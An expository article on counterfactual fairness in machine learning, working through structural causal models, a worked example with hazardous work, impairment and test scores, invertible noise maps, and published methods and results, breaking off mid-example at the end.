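# Counterfactual fairness when the sensitive attribute has causes: exogenous noise, invertible maps and their limits

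## Causal models, counterfactuals and counterfactual fairness

A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if that person would have received the same prediction had a sensitive attribute, such as their race, sex or disability, been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed this criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) for fields such as insurance, lending, hiring and policing, where the records used to train a predictor may reflect past discrimination. We write S for the sensitive attribute; many papers write A and call it the "protected attribute".

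Features that S has influenced are difficult to handle. A test score may reflect both what someone knows and the effects of an impairment, and an address may reflect both a family's preferences and a history of segregated housing. Removing every such feature can leave almost nothing to predict from, but using them unchanged lets S influence the prediction.

Deleting S from the data and keeping the rest, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, does not guarantee fair predictions. Kusner and colleagues show this with an example from car insurance. An insurer wants to predict each customer's accident rate, Y, and can see whether the customer prefers red cars, X. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars, but the insurer has no measure of aggressiveness, U. Members of one racial group also like red cars, for reasons unconnected with their driving, and have no more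 accidents than anyone else. An insurer who sets prices by the colour of the car alone will charge that group more.

The failure can be calculated in a linear version of the example. Let X = αS + βU and Y = γU, with S and U independent and with variances v_S and v_U. A least-squares regression of Y on X alone gives the prediction λX, where λ = βγv_U / (α²v_S + β²v_U). Since X contains the term αS, the price depends on race. A regression of Y on both X and S gives (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)S, which reduces to γU when we substitute the equation for X, so the price no longer depends on race. Suppose all three coefficients and both variances equal 1. The price based on colour alone is then X/2, so a driver with U = 1 pays 0.5 if S = 0 and 1 if S = 1. The price based on both colour and race is X − S, so the driver pays 1 in either case, but the insurer must record race to calculate it.

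Including S in the regression does not always make the prediction fair either. The second regression is fair only because race does not affect accidents in this invented world. In another example from the same paper, a city predicts arrests from the neighbourhood where people live. Segregation has shaped who lives where, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there. The outcome equation becomes Y = γU + θX, and a regression on X and S now gives a prediction containing the term αθS, because the prediction includes the effect of policing. Whether this procedure is fair therefore depends on which variables cause which.

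### Equations, graphs and interventions

A structural causal model represents causal relations as a set of equations, one for each observed variable. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms, written U, are exogenous, meaning that no observed variable causes them. In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) explain that factors outside the model determine the exogenous values, and that these determine all the other values through the equations.

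A small invented example with three observed variables is enough to show how the pieces work:

P = U_P

S = 0.5P + U_S

X = 2P − S + U_X

P is a person's past exposure to hazardous work, the sensitive attribute S is the severity of an impairment, and X is a score on a test that an employer uses. All three are in standardised units, with zero as the average. Hazardous work makes impairment worse. It also raises the score directly, as it might on a test of trade knowledge, while impairment lowers the score. The noise terms U_P, U_S and U_X are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variances 4, 1 and 1 respectively. Their independence is an assumption about the world, since it rules out any hidden factor that acts on two of the variables.

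A causal graph shows the same model without the numbers. It has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here P → S, P → X and S → X. P is a causal parent of S because P appears in the equation for S. A descendant of S is any variable reachable from S by following arrows forwards, so X is a descendant of S and P is not. The graphs in this literature contain no loops, so nothing is its own cause and the noise values determine everything else.

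Unlike a regression equation, a structural equation has a causal direction. The equation for S implies that a different work history would have led to a different degree of impairment, but not that curing the impairment would alter the work history. Intervening on S means replacing its equation with a constant, say S = 0, and leaving every other equation unchanged. This removes the arrow from P to S, because P no longer affects the value of S.

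Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference between intervening and observing with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. The days when the sprinkler happens to run for ten minutes fall disproportionately in a particular season, but the days when somebody sets it to ten minutes do not.

In the example of the impaired worker, conditioning on severity and intervening on it give opposite answers. Among people with severity S = s, average exposure to hazardous work is also s, so their average score is 2s − s = s. People with severity 2 score 2 on average, and people with severity 0 score 0. Setting everyone's severity to 2 would not change their work histories, and the average score would be −2. The observed association is positive because more impaired people also have more of the experience that the test rewards.

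### From a person's data to their counterfactual twin

An intervention on a whole population gives averages, whereas a counterfactual concerns one person and starts from what is already known about them. Kusner and colleagues use a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: abduction, action and prediction. For example, one could ask what the test score of a person with P = 2, S = 2 and X = 4 would have been if their impairment had been of average severity, S = 0.

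Abduction infers the noise values from the data. The first equation gives U_P = 2. The second gives U_S = 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, so this person's impairment is somewhat worse than expected from their work history. The third gives U_X = 4 − 2 × 2 + 2 = 2, so their score is two points above what their exposure and impairment imply. Action replaces the equation for S with S = 0. Prediction then runs the altered model with the person's own noise values. P stays at 2, and X becomes 2 × 2 − 0 + 2 = 6.

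| Variable | Recorded value | Noise value | Value after setting S to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, hazardous work | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S, severity of impairment | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| X, test score | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The last column is the person's counterfactual twin, meaning the data they would have had if the sensitive attribute alone had been set to another value and its effects had followed. Overwriting S and leaving the rest unchanged gives a different record, P = 2, S = 0, X = 4, which still includes the two-point loss that the impairment caused on the test.

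Cutting the arrow into S in the action step also matters, but, as *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) observes, only when the attribute has causes in the model. A root attribute is a sensitive attribute with no causal parents in the model, so it has no incoming arrow to cut. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) give an example of a root attribute in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, prompted by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority scores people for fraud, nationality N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and income is I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U_I. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his noise value is 0.2, and as an immigrant he would have had an income of 0.7. The impaired worker's impairment, however, does have a cause in the model. Cutting the arrow keeps P at 2, so the twin has done the same years of hazardous work but has a milder impairment.

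The arithmetic is this simple because each equation can be solved for its noise term. Often, many noise values fit the data. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over those values, which Kusner and colleagues obtain by updating a prior with the person's data. The twin is then a distribution too.

### The definition and what satisfies it

Let Ŷ be a predictor and let W stand for all of a person's observed features other than S, which in the example means P and X. Write Ŷ(s′) for the prediction that results from setting S to s′ and recomputing everything that depends on it. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with S = s and W = w,

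Pr( Ŷ(s) = y | S = s, W = w ) = Pr( Ŷ(s′) = y | S = s, W = w )

for every prediction y and every value s′ that the attribute can take. In words: given everything on record about this person, the prediction they receive has the same distribution as the one they would have received with a different value of S. The condition after the bar is identical on the two sides. The right-hand side does not look at other people who in fact have the value s′; it looks at this person, with noise values inferred from their actual data, in a model where somebody has reset S. When the data fix the noise exactly and the predictor involves no randomness of its own, the formula says simply that a person and their twin must get the same number.

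A predictor equal to the test score, Ŷ = X, fails because it gives the person 4 and the twin 6. The predictor Ŷ = X + S passes because it gives both of them 6. It gives any person and their twin the same prediction, since X + S equals 2P + U_X, which does not contain S. As in the red car example, the fair predictor takes S as an input and uses it to cancel S's effect on another feature.

Such a predictor can look unfair to someone comparing files. Suppose a second person has the same work history and score but an average impairment: P = 2, S = 0, X = 4. The predictor X + S gives this person 4 and the first person 6, though their files differ only in S. Kusner and colleagues discuss this effect in a supplement to their paper. Two people with the same score but different values of S must also differ in their noise. Here the predictions differ because U_X is 2 for the first person and 0 for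 the second. Comparing people with matching files does not test counterfactual fairness, though it is a reasonable way to investigate some other questions about a decision process.

Counterfactual fairness does not require a predictor to be accurate. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, points out that a coin toss satisfies the definition. Counterfactual fairness also depends on the assumed causal model, because a different graph or different equations would give each person a different counterfactual twin. Kusner and colleagues concede that such assumptions are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable.

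Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper gives a way to satisfy the definition using only the graph. It states that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function of variables that are not descendants of S. The proof follows the three steps. Let V be any variable that is not a descendant of S. Abduction uses the person's actual data for both s and s′, so it gives the same noise, or the same distribution over noise, in each case. Action changes only the equation for S. Prediction computes V from equations that do not involve S, directly or through intermediate variables, because no chain of arrows leads from S to V. V is therefore the same under s and s′, and so is any function of such variables.

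Among the impaired worker's features, only P is not a descendant of S. The noise terms are not descendants of S either, since no observed variable causes them, and much of the later work builds predictors on noise values recovered from the data. The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, X + S is fair even though X is a descendant of S, because the effect of S cancels. This cancellation depends on the exact equations, whereas applying the lemma requires knowing only which variables are descendants of S.

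The accuracy lost by following the lemma's recipe depends on how much lies downstream of the sensitive attribute. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied the recipe to records of 395 secondary-school students, with sex as the sensitive attribute and the mathematics grade as the outcome. A graph estimated from the data placed four features downstream of sex: study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. When a model used every feature, including sex, its predictions differed by an average of 0.76 grade points between the actual and the counterfactual data. Deleting sex reduced the difference to 0.25. Deleting the four descendants as well reduced it to zero, while the root mean squared prediction error rose only from 3.49 to 3.51. The zero follows from the lemma if one accepts the graph, so it is not independent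 evidence of fairness, but the 0.25 is an estimate of the unfairness that remains in this data set under unawareness, when only sex is deleted.

Requiring fairness increased prediction error more on artificial data. Zuo and colleagues generated random graphs with ten variables, and the error rose from 0.62 with all features to 1.07 with only the true non-descendants of the sensitive attribute. In roughly a tenth of the graphs, nearly every variable was a descendant of the attribute, so the fair predictor had very few features to use.

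Demographic parity, an older and simpler criterion, requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group that S defines: Pr(Ŷ = y | S = s) = Pr(Ŷ = y | S = s′) for all y, s and s′. Because it compares groups, anyone can check it from a list of predictions and attributes, without a causal model. Counterfactual fairness instead compares a person with a counterfactual version of that person, which no data set contains. Silva shows that in general neither criterion implies the other.

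### Does anything cause the sensitive attribute?

The definition does not restrict what causes S, but most papers draw S as a root attribute. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, report that in almost all the models they found in the literature on counterfactuals and fairness, S has no observed cause and shares no hidden cause with another variable, and the noise terms are assumed to be independent. They cite five papers, including the one by Kusner and colleagues. They consider this treatment of S sensible in many settings, remarking that nothing could be said to cause a person's gender or many disabilities.

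Newer papers make similar assumptions. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, write that sex and race in tabular data usually stand for immutable genetic information, which other attributes do not cause. They make an exception for photographs, where the attribute is a visible characteristic that other things can influence. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) assumes that the exogenous variable behind a person's features is independent of S. That assumption fails in the impaired worker's model, where U_P affects the test score through P and is correlated with S because hazardous work causes impairment.

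Assuming that S is a root also makes the mathematics easier. Data alone usually leave the direction of some arrows open, so the method of Zuo and colleagues cannot always determine whether a feature is a descendant of S. They adopt the assumption, which they describe as "often true in real-world datasets", and prove that every feature is then either definitely a descendant of S or definitely not.

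*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that causal diagrams that include sex or race make sense only if these are inherent attributes of individuals, an assumption that users of the diagrams seldom state. If race is instead a social status, it is much less clear what setting S to another value would change. Kusner and colleagues had already answered a related objection, that such attributes cannot be causes at all. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, each of which may be feasible even if all of them together are not. Experiments that randomise the names on job applications make one such change, to the race that an employer perceives. This is a fair defence of talking about race as a cause, but it leaves open what else belongs in the bundle, and hence which variables come before race and which after.

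Some authors draw arrows into race. Kusner and colleagues mention the mother's race as a direct cause of a person's race, and advise modellers who include it to treat it as sensitive too, though some later authors dispute this advice. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses a diagram in which birthplace is a cause of both race and a recidivism score.

Given the variables in a typical data set, it is easy to defend drawing sex as a root of the causal graph, with no causes of its own. Zuo and colleagues note that education and salary cannot cause it. Other characteristics protected by discrimination law, most clearly religion, fit this assumption badly. Chockler and Halpern give the parents' religion as a likely cause of a person's religion, and Zuo and colleagues mention place of origin. Both may also affect schooling, income and where someone lives,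 through routes that don't involve the person's own beliefs.

The remark by Fawkes and colleagues fits disabilities present from birth. But a back injury or hearing loss in middle age may have causes that include the person's occupation, age and income, all of which an employer or insurer could well have on file and want to use. The worker with P = 2 and S = 2 is an example.

Marital status is even further from being a root. American fair-lending law protects it, according to the table of anti-discrimination rules in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024). People marry, stay single or divorce partly because of their age, earnings and religion, and a loan application records at least the first two.

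Researchers have had few chances to encounter these cases. Simson and colleagues examined 36 tabular data sets that appear in 142 publications on fair classification. None of the data sets had a variable for religion or belief. Three had a variable for disability or health, but none of the surveyed experiments treated it as the protected attribute. All eight legal instruments in their table protect religion, and five protect disability.

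## Fair prediction from inverted noise

Lemma 1 allows a predictor to use noise terms, but an employer's files hold scores and work histories, so the employer has to calculate the noise from those. This is simplest when S is a root attribute. Suppose, for this section only, that the worker's impairment dates from birth and hazardous work has no effect on it, so S = U_S. The other equations are still P = U_P and X = 2P − S + U_X, and the noise variances are still 4 for U_P and 1 for each of the others.

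### One map and its inverse

List the variables in causal order, causes before effects, and substitute each equation into the later ones. The observed variables disappear from the right-hand sides, which leaves a single map g from noise to data:

g(u_P, u_S, u_X) = (u_P, u_S, 2u_P − u_S + u_X)

*Causal Fair Metric* (2023) builds g in this way for any causal model without loops. If every equation has exactly one solution for its own noise term, g has an inverse. This inverse map takes a person's data back to the noise values that produced them:

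g⁻¹(p, s, x) = (p, s, x − 2p + s)

The worker with P = 2, S = 2 and X = 4 therefore has noise values (2, 2, 2). U_S is now 2 rather than 1, because work history no longer explains any of the impairment.

Many models have such an inverse. In an additive noise model, each variable equals a function of its causes plus a noise term, so subtracting the function's value from the variable gives the noise, however complicated the function is. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) uses these models as its main example of a one-to-one correspondence between noise and data.

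Setting S to s′ changes the map to g_s′(u_P, u_S, u_X) = (u_P, s′, 2u_P − s′ + u_X). The counterfactual twin of a person with data v is then

twin = g_s′( g⁻¹(v) )

Applying the inverse map is the abduction step, switching from g to g_s′ is the action, and evaluating g_s′ is the prediction. For the worker and s′ = 0, the formula gives g_0(2, 2, 2) = (2, 0, 6), the same twin as before.

Training a fair predictor involves applying g⁻¹ to every training record, discarding U_S, and fitting any regression or classifier to the outcome using the remaining noise values. Scoring a new applicant involves inverting their record and using their values for the same noise variables as inputs. When S is a root attribute, U_S is equivalent to S, so a predictor that used U_S would depend directly on S. The next section explains why the predictor also excludes U_S when S has causes.

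To prove that such a predictor is counterfactually fair, let v be a person's record and v′ their twin's. In v′, each variable other than S satisfies its usual equation, with the twin's values for its causes and the person's original noise. The inverse map solves that equation for the noise, and since the solution is unique, it recovers the original value. So g⁻¹(v) and g⁻¹(v′) agree in every component except U_S, and a predictor that does not use U_S gives the same answer for both records. In the example, the inverse of the twin's record (2, 0, 6) is (2, 0, 2), which differs from the person's (2, 2, 2) only in the middle component, U_S.

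Suppose the employer wants to predict a later performance rating, Y = X + U_Y, where U_Y is independent of everything else and has variance 1. The best unrestricted predictor is X, with a mean squared error of 1. The best predictor from U_P and U_X is 2U_P + U_X, which can be computed from the file as X + S, the fair predictor from the previous section. Its mean squared error is 2. An employer who used only observed features that S does not affect would have P alone, and the best predictor would be 2P, with an error of 3. Recovering U_X therefore halves the increase in error due to fairness, from 2 to 1.

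### When many noise values fit the data

Suppose instead that the employer records only whether an applicant scored at least 3. An applicant with P = 2 and S = 2 scores 2 + U_X, so a recorded fail shows only that U_X is below 1. With S = 0, the same applicant would have scored 4 + U_X and passed unless U_X was below −1. If U_X is standard Gaussian, the probability that it is above −1, given that it is below 1, is about 0.81, so the applicant would have passed with that probability.

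In such cases, training a predictor on the noise requires sampling from the distribution that abduction returns. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) distinguishes abduction from inversion. Abduction is relative to a stated causal model and is only as good as that model's assumptions. Inversion is a numerical procedure, and running a network backwards guarantees nothing about causes unless the network is the causal model's own mechanism. Later sections discuss whether that mechanism can be learned from data.

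### The 2017 algorithm and its three levels

The training algorithm of Kusner and colleagues, FairLearning, covers both situations. It takes a data set and a causal model as given, and runs as follows:

1. For each person in the training data, draw m samples of the noise from its distribution given that person's features and sensitive attribute.
2. Replace the person's record with m copies, each with one of the samples and the same outcome.
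3. Fit a predictor to the enlarged data set, using as inputs only the sampled noise and the features that are not descendants of S.
4. For a new person, average the predictions over the distribution of the noise given their data.

When no formula gives the distribution, the algorithm samples it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores a distribution through a long series of small random moves. If the model is invertible, the m copies are identical and the procedure reduces to the one in the example. The outcome Y may help estimate the causal model, but the abduction step leaves it out because Y is unknown when the predictor is in use.

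Some earlier methods also extracted hidden features from data and penalised them for varying with S. Kusner and colleagues argue that this penalty is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness, which depends instead on whether the equation linking the hidden feature and S to the data describes a real causal mechanism. If it does, the inferred noise needs no further correction.

They distinguish three levels of causal assumption, in increasing order of strength:

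- Level 1 uses only observed features that are not descendants of S, and needs no more than a partial causal ordering.
- Level 2 adds hidden variables that influence the observed ones with some randomness, so that abduction gives a distribution.
- Level 3 assumes a fully deterministic model, for example one with additive errors, and uses the calculated errors as inputs.

The example above, where U_X is the remainder after subtracting the effects of P and S, is at Level 3.

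### Predicting law-school grades

Kusner and colleagues tested the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from their entrance exam (LSAT) score and earlier grade-point average (GPA). Race and sex were the sensitive attributes. Because the researchers believed that both had affected every other variable, Level 1 left them with no features.

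For Level 2 they assumed a hidden variable, knowledge, that raises GPA, LSAT and first-year grades and is independent of race and sex. They inferred its distribution for each student and predicted first-year grades from it. For Level 3 they regressed GPA and LSAT separately on race and sex and used the two residuals as the recovered noise. The residuals may be correlated with each other, but the model assumes they are independent of race and sex. Ordinary regression is enough here because the model treats race and sex as roots. If something else caused both race and GPA, the regression would mix its influence with the effect of race.

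| Predictor | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

The Level 3 predictor's error is about 5 per cent higher than the full model's and under 3 per cent higher than the unaware model's. The comparison does not show how much the residuals contribute to its accuracy, because it includes no predictor that gives every student the same grade.

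To test the two unfair models, the researchers assumed the Level 2 model was true and used it to simulate students with their actual and counterfactual attributes. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed, and the unaware model's shifted somewhat less. Changing sex made little difference to either model's predictions because the fitted effects of sex on GPA and LSAT were small.

### Merging a person with their twin

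The Level 2 law-school model replaces each student's GPA and LSAT with a single number. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (Zuo, Khalili and Zhang, 2023) proposes an algorithm designed to keep more of the features. It samples a person's noise u and generates a twin for every other value of S. It then applies a symmetric function, which ignores the order of its inputs, to the features of the person and all the twins. The simplest choice is the average. A predictor trained on this average and u may take any form.

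For example, if the worker's impairment could only be 2 or 0, the two possible test scores would be 4 and 6, and the predictor would receive their average, 5. If the worker had been born with S = 0, the same two scores would be averaged in the opposite order, so the predictor would still receive 5. The noise is also the same in both cases, so the inputs match and the prediction is counterfactually fair.

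Zuo, Khalili and Zhang used sex as the sensitive attribute and predicted either whether an adult earns more than $50,000 or a student's law-school grade. They generated the twins with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into hidden variables and reconstructs it from them. In the results below, the gap is the average absolute difference between the predictions for a person and their twin.

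| Method | Income: accuracy | Income: gap | Grades: mean squared error | Grades: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.814 | 0.234 | 0.866 | 0.135 |
| Non-descendants of S only | 0.760 | 0 by design | 0.890 | 0 by design |
| Penalty for gaps in training | 0.788 | 0.087 | 0.862 | 0.104 |
| Average of person and twin | 0.795 | 0.013 | 0.869 | 0.066 |

On the income data, averaging recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that the strictest method lost. Its advantage shrank under another causal graph, with an accuracy of 0.793 against 0.786. On the grade data under that graph, the penalty method had a slightly smaller gap than averaging, 0.099 against 0.108.

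Under the theorem, the gap should be exactly zero, but none of these gaps is. The proof assumes that running the algorithm on the twin's record recovers the same noise and the same pair of records. An autoencoder reconstructs data imperfectly, so the twin's record probably gives slightly different noise and a slightly different average. On the law-school data, the remaining gap was at least about half that of the unconstrained model.

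### The best fair predictor and its cost

Another way to obtain a fair predictor is to merge the predictions rather than the features. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, proved that it is optimal, and calculated how much predictive performance is lost by requiring fairness. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025), which extends counterfactual fairness from single predictions to sets of possible outcomes, lists this method alongside the earlier ones.

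They assume that U, the noise behind the features, is independent of S, and that for each fixed value of S the map between U and the features is invertible. In this subsection U therefore excludes U_S. Let S be 0 or 1, let p be the share of people with S = 1, and let m_1(u) and m_0(u) be the average outcomes among people with noise u and S = 1 or S = 0, respectively. Because the map is invertible, an unconstrained predictor with enough data can learn these averages from the features and S. It predicts m_1(u) for people with S = 1 and m_0(u) for people with S = 0.

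A fair predictor must give a person and their twin the same number, so it can assign only one number, c, to everyone with noise u. Independence means that a share p of those people have S = 1, whatever u is. The expected squared error of c exceeds that of the unconstrained predictor by

p(m_1(u) − c)² + (1 − p)(m_0(u) − c)²

This is smallest at c = p·m_1(u) + (1 − p)·m_0(u). The best fair prediction is therefore a weighted average of what the unconstrained predictor would give the person and the twin, where the weights are the shares of the two groups in the population. Substituting c back and averaging over u gives the accuracy lost:

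extra squared error = p(1 − p) · E[ (m_1(U) − m_0(U))² ]

No counterfactually fair predictor can do better under these assumptions. The increase in expected loss from requiring fairness is zero if S makes no difference to the expected outcome once U is known, and it is largest, other things being equal, when the groups are the same size. For classification with the usual logarithmic loss, this increase is the conditional mutual information between S and Y given U, which measures how much S reveals about the outcome once U is known.

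Zhou and colleagues tested the result on artificial data with X = S + U and Y = X + U + ε, where U and ε are standard Gaussian variables. Here m_1 − m_0 is always 1, and with groups of equal size, exact fairness raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.25. They also used a version in which Y depends on the cube of X. There m_1 − m_0 is 1 + 3u + 3u², its mean square is 43, and the error rises from 1 to 11.75. The increase in error thus depends on how strongly S affects the outcome. By the same argument, when the attribute has many values, the error rises by the variance of the expected outcome across values of S, averaged over U. In the worker's case this is the variance of S, which is 1, so the error rises from 1 to 2.

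Since S is independent of U, the average p·m_1(u) + (1 − p)·m_0(u) is the expected outcome given U = u. Regressing the outcome on the recovered noise, as in the 2017 method, therefore converges to the same optimal predictor if the regression is flexible enough and has enough data. Averaging the features of person and twin adds no information either, because U determines that average. In the artificial experiments, where every method had the true noise and twins, all three had a gap of zero and merging predictions gave the lowest error. That advantage must come from how well each method learns from a limited sample, and it might disappear with more data.

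Merging predictions works with any existing predictor and requires no retraining, but the estimated twins must be accurate. If the predictor's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, and no estimated twin is more than ε from the true one, the average gap is at most Lε. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the twins and the noise, merging predictions remained the best of the three methods. When they added a small constant error instead, merging predictions was still the most accurate, but the older methods were fairer.

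*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* finds the best fair predictor when only part of the noise is recoverable. In its example, a student's ability can be recovered from coursework but temporary disturbances cannot, so a counterfactual keeps the ability and redraws the disturbances at random. Fairness then requires that, among students of equal ability, predictions have the same distribution in every group. The best fair predictor ranks each student's unconstrained prediction among those for students of the same group and ability, then replaces it with the average of the predictions at that rank across groups.

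On the law-school data, with race as the sensitive attribute, this method's error was 5.4 per cent above that of an unconstrained model, and 0.9 per cent of the original unfairness remained. A predictor that used only the inferred ability had an error 8.6 per cent above the unconstrained model's and left 0.15 per cent of the unfairness. When an autoencoder estimated the ability, both methods came within 0.4 per cent of the unconstrained error, but 20 and 40 per cent of the unfairness remained.

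The same paper shows that partial fairness can reduce accuracy much less than exact fairness does. If a decision-maker tolerates a fraction α of the unconstrained predictor's unfairness, the accuracy loss is (1 − √α)² of the loss under exact fairness. Tolerating a quarter of the unfairness therefore removes three quarters of the loss.

### A filter on information

Silva, who proposed the criterion with three others, describes it as a constraint on a predictor, comparable to a filter on the information that may reach it. The filter does not determine how the predictor should use the information it lets through. An employer who minds missing a good applicant more than hiring a poor one can choose a loss function that reflects this and minimise it over the recovered noise. The squared error in the formulas above is also a choice made by the predictor's builders.

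The filter also allows more than a ban on features would. The test score lies on the causal path from impairment to rating, and some other causal criteria would exclude it. Counterfactual fairness permits its use as evidence about the noise, or about the scores a person would have had under each value of S. Silva's example is a predictor that adds the two possible scores with positive weights. Two people from the previous section have the same work history and score but impairments of 2 and 0. The possible scores are 4 and 6 for the first and 2 and 4 for the second, so with weights of one half their predictions are 5 and 3.

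Those predictions do not change what will happen after the applicants start work. In the example, the impairment keeps lowering the rating, and both applicants can expect a 4. Silva raises this problem for students who will face the same obstacles after admission and for business owners whose customers are prejudiced. A loan on fair terms may leave such an owner in debt. He argues that lenders and universities should not leave applicants with all the risk. He suggests public or charitable funds to cover part of the loss, tax incentives for banks, and easier transfers between degree programmes.

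## What changes in the construction when the sensitive attribute has causes

Suppose again that hazardous work makes impairment worse, so that S = 0.5P + U_S. The map from noise to data is then

g(u_P, u_S, u_X) = (u_P, 0.5u_P + u_S, 1.5u_P − u_S + u_X)

and its inverse is

g⁻¹(p, s, x) = (p, s − 0.5p, x − 2p + s)

Only the middle component of the inverse differs from the version for an impairment present from birth. The worker with P = 2, S = 2 and X = 4 has noise values (2, 1, 2) instead of (2, 2, 2). The proof that a predictor built from U_P and U_X is counterfactually fair still holds, because it doesn't depend on the equation for S. The first difficulty is estimating U_X.

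### What moves and what stays

Setting S deletes only the arrows into S, so P keeps its value and only X, a descendant of S, changes. A variable that is correlated with S but doesn't descend from it also keeps its value. If the employer's file also recorded a trade certificate that depended only on work history, the more impaired workers would hold it more often, but the worker's twin would have the same certificate status as the worker.

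The arrow from P to S changes how the employer must estimate U_X. Kusner and colleagues took residuals from a regression on the sensitive attributes alone in the law-school data, but that method no longer recovers the noise here. In the worker's model, the covariance of X and S is 2 and the variance of S is 2, so regressing X on S alone gives a slope of 1 and a residual of X − S. That residual is 2 for the worker and 6 for the twin. The gap of 4 is twice the gap between their raw scores, so a predictor based on the residual is less fair than one based on the raw score.

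The slope has the wrong sign because the regression leaves out work history. A regression of X on both P and S gives 2P − S. Its residual is U_X, which is 2 for both the worker and the twin. The employer therefore needs P in this regression even if the final predictor does not use it.

### Two ways to set the attribute

When the impairment dates from birth, setting S to 0 amounts to setting U_S to 0 for everyone. When P affects S, the noise value that produces S = s′ is

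u_S = s′ − 0.5p

and so depends on the person's work history. For a worker with P = 2, a severity of zero requires U_S = −1, to offset the impairment of 1 that the exposure would otherwise cause. For someone with P = −2 it requires U_S = 1.

Anyone who can edit the equations doesn't need this formula, because they can replace the equation for S with S = 0, as in the original three-step procedure. U_S stays 1 but no longer affects anything.

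Replacement is harder when a neural network has learned the model. *Causal normalizing flows* (Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera, 2023) studies networks that compute an invertible function from data to noise. They take the variables in causal order and turn each one into a noise value using only that variable and the ones before it. In the other direction, such a network may compute X from the noise without using the value it computed for S. For the test score, it would then have learned the formula 1.5u_P − u_S + u_X, in which S does not appear. Overwriting the network's output for S with 0 would leave the score at 4, and the resulting record, (2, 0, 4), would still include the loss due to the impairment.

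Their solution is to leave the network as it is and adjust the noise. For the worker, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Apply the network to the record (2, 2, 4), which gives the noise values (2, 1, 2).
2. Overwrite S in the record, which gives (2, 0, 4).
3. Apply the network to the altered record and keep only the new noise value for S, which is −1.
4. Run the network in reverse from (2, −1, 2), which gives the twin (2, 0, 6).

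In step 3 the network also returns 0 for U_X, because it treats (2, 0, 4) as a real person's record. The procedure discards that value and keeps the original U_X of 2.

Even with the equations unchanged, P no longer influences X through S, because the −0.5p term in the adjusted noise u_S = s′ − 0.5p cancels the effect of P on S. Substituting this noise into the formula for X gives 1.5p − (s′ − 0.5p) + u_X = 2p − s′ + u_X, the same score as replacing the equation for S with S = s′. Javaloy and colleagues prove the same cancellation for nonlinear models by differentiating the condition that S stays at s′.

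The two methods thus produce the same twin, but they assign different noise to it:

| | P | S | X | U_P | U_S | U_X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker as recorded | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Twin, equation replaced | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Twin, noise adjusted | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

Replacing the equation for S and adjusting its noise also imply different noise distributions when someone sets S to 0 for the whole population. Replacing the equation leaves the noises independent. Adjusting the noise makes U_S equal to −0.5U_P for every person, so the noises are no longer independent, even though the altered model generates the same data.

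Methods designed for root attributes can give wrong results here. Javaloy and colleagues describe a shortcut in CAREFL, an earlier flow-based method. The shortcut computes the noise for S from an artificial record with the desired value of S and zeros everywhere else. For S = 0 that record is (0, 0, 0), so the shortcut sets U_S to 0. Running the model forward with the worker's other noise values then gives S = 1 and X = 5 instead of 0 and 6. Severity always misses its target by 0.5p, so the error is zero only for people of average exposure or when the arrow from P to S is absent.

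Cutting arrows inside a network can fail too. VACA, a method based on graph neural networks, cuts the connections into the intervened variable in every layer. Javaloy and colleagues give a counterexample with three variables:

Z₁ = U₁

Z₂ = Z₁²U₂

Z₃ = 2Z₁ + Z₂/Z₁ + Z₂/Z₁² + U₃

Suppose Z₁ = 2 and U₃ = 0, and we set Z₂ to 4. The correct value of Z₃ is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. A two-layer network can reproduce the original model exactly and still give 12 after the cut, because its middle layer holds a partial result, Z₁U₂, which the cut overwrites with 4 as though it were Z₂. Adjusting the noise to U₂ = 1 instead gives the correct value, 7.

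### Twins that no noise value can produce

Gaussian noise can take any value, so in the worker's model some value of U_S always produces the desired severity. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2024), in *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*, give a model in which none may exist. V₁ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, U₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and

V₂ = V₁U₂

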